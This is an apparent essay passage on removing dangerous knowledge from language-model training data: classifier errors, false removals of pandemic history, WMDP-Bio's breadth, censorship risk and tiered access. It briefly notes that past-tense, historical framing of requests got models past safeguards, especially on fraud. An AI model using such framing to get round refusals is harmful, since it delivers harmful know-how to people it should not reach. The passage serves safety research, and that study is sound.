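A useful account of a weapons programme has to include who ran it, their reasons, what they did to their victims and how the world found out. Readers can't understand why a programme failed without knowing roughly what it was meant to do, so the account often needs some science too, but rarely details such as the temperature of a reaction or the order of the steps.

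Safe-completion training can in principle draw this line within a single answer, but a filter that removes whole documents has to either keep or discard all of a 400-page history that contains two pages of dangerous procedure. Passage removal could cut the two pages and keep the rest, but it needs a classifier that can find them. Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with their reference labels on 11% of tokens, even though medicine has a distinctive vocabulary.

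The filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed some ordinary history by mistake, even with the classifier's help. O'Brien and colleagues examined random samples of the removed text, which included a news report about oil prices during the Omicron wave of Covid-19 and a Wikipedia article about a college basketball tournament cancelled because of the pandemic. Writing about the pandemic's social and economic effects was a common source of false alarms. A model trained on the remaining text might know less about the history of the early 2020s, and the four tests of general ability would probably not reveal it.

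The measure of success can also be too broad. One WMDP-Bio question asks why microbiologists and historians find it hard to distinguish natural epidemics from deliberate attacks. A model that has forgotten the answer scores as safer, although the question is about historical evidence and would not help an attacker.

Filtering suits advanced biology because the dangerous knowledge is precise, appears in relatively few documents and is written in technical words that are rare elsewhere. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is why their filter worked when earlier attempts to make models safer by filtering out toxic text had mixed results. Much of the knowledge that historical framing draws out lacks these features. Past-tense requests worked especially well on topics such as fraud, and accounts of old frauds appear in court reports, newspapers, memoirs and novels, mostly in everyday words. No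 short list of terms would catch these accounts, and a filter broad enough to catch them would also remove a lot of social history.

Models can also learn from scattered fragments. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 learned some French from short phrases in English web pages, although its developers had tried to train it only on English documents. Similarly, if a hundred books each mention a method in passing, a filter could miss those mentions and the model could still learn the method. A procedure that appears in only one technical report is easier to remove, but the model may not have been able to reproduce it reliably anyway.

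Removing knowledge also carries a political risk. *Position* (2026), a paper on how governments could use alignment methods for censorship, warns that simple keyword or website filters can remove specific facts or historical events. Anyone who filters a public dataset can also affect other developers' models without those developers knowing. The same method can remove information about nerve agent synthesis or about a massacre, so outsiders need to know what a developer has removed. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading companies had mentioned filtering dangerous material, but none had published precise details of what they removed or how they tested the result.

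For models that stay on a company's servers, Rathi and Radford suggest offering a filtered version to the public and a full version to trusted users. O'Brien and colleagues similarly propose a filtered model that can search a database of dual-use material, but only for users the company trusts. Either approach could serve a university historian of chemical weapons, but an amateur or a student might find it harder to qualify for access.
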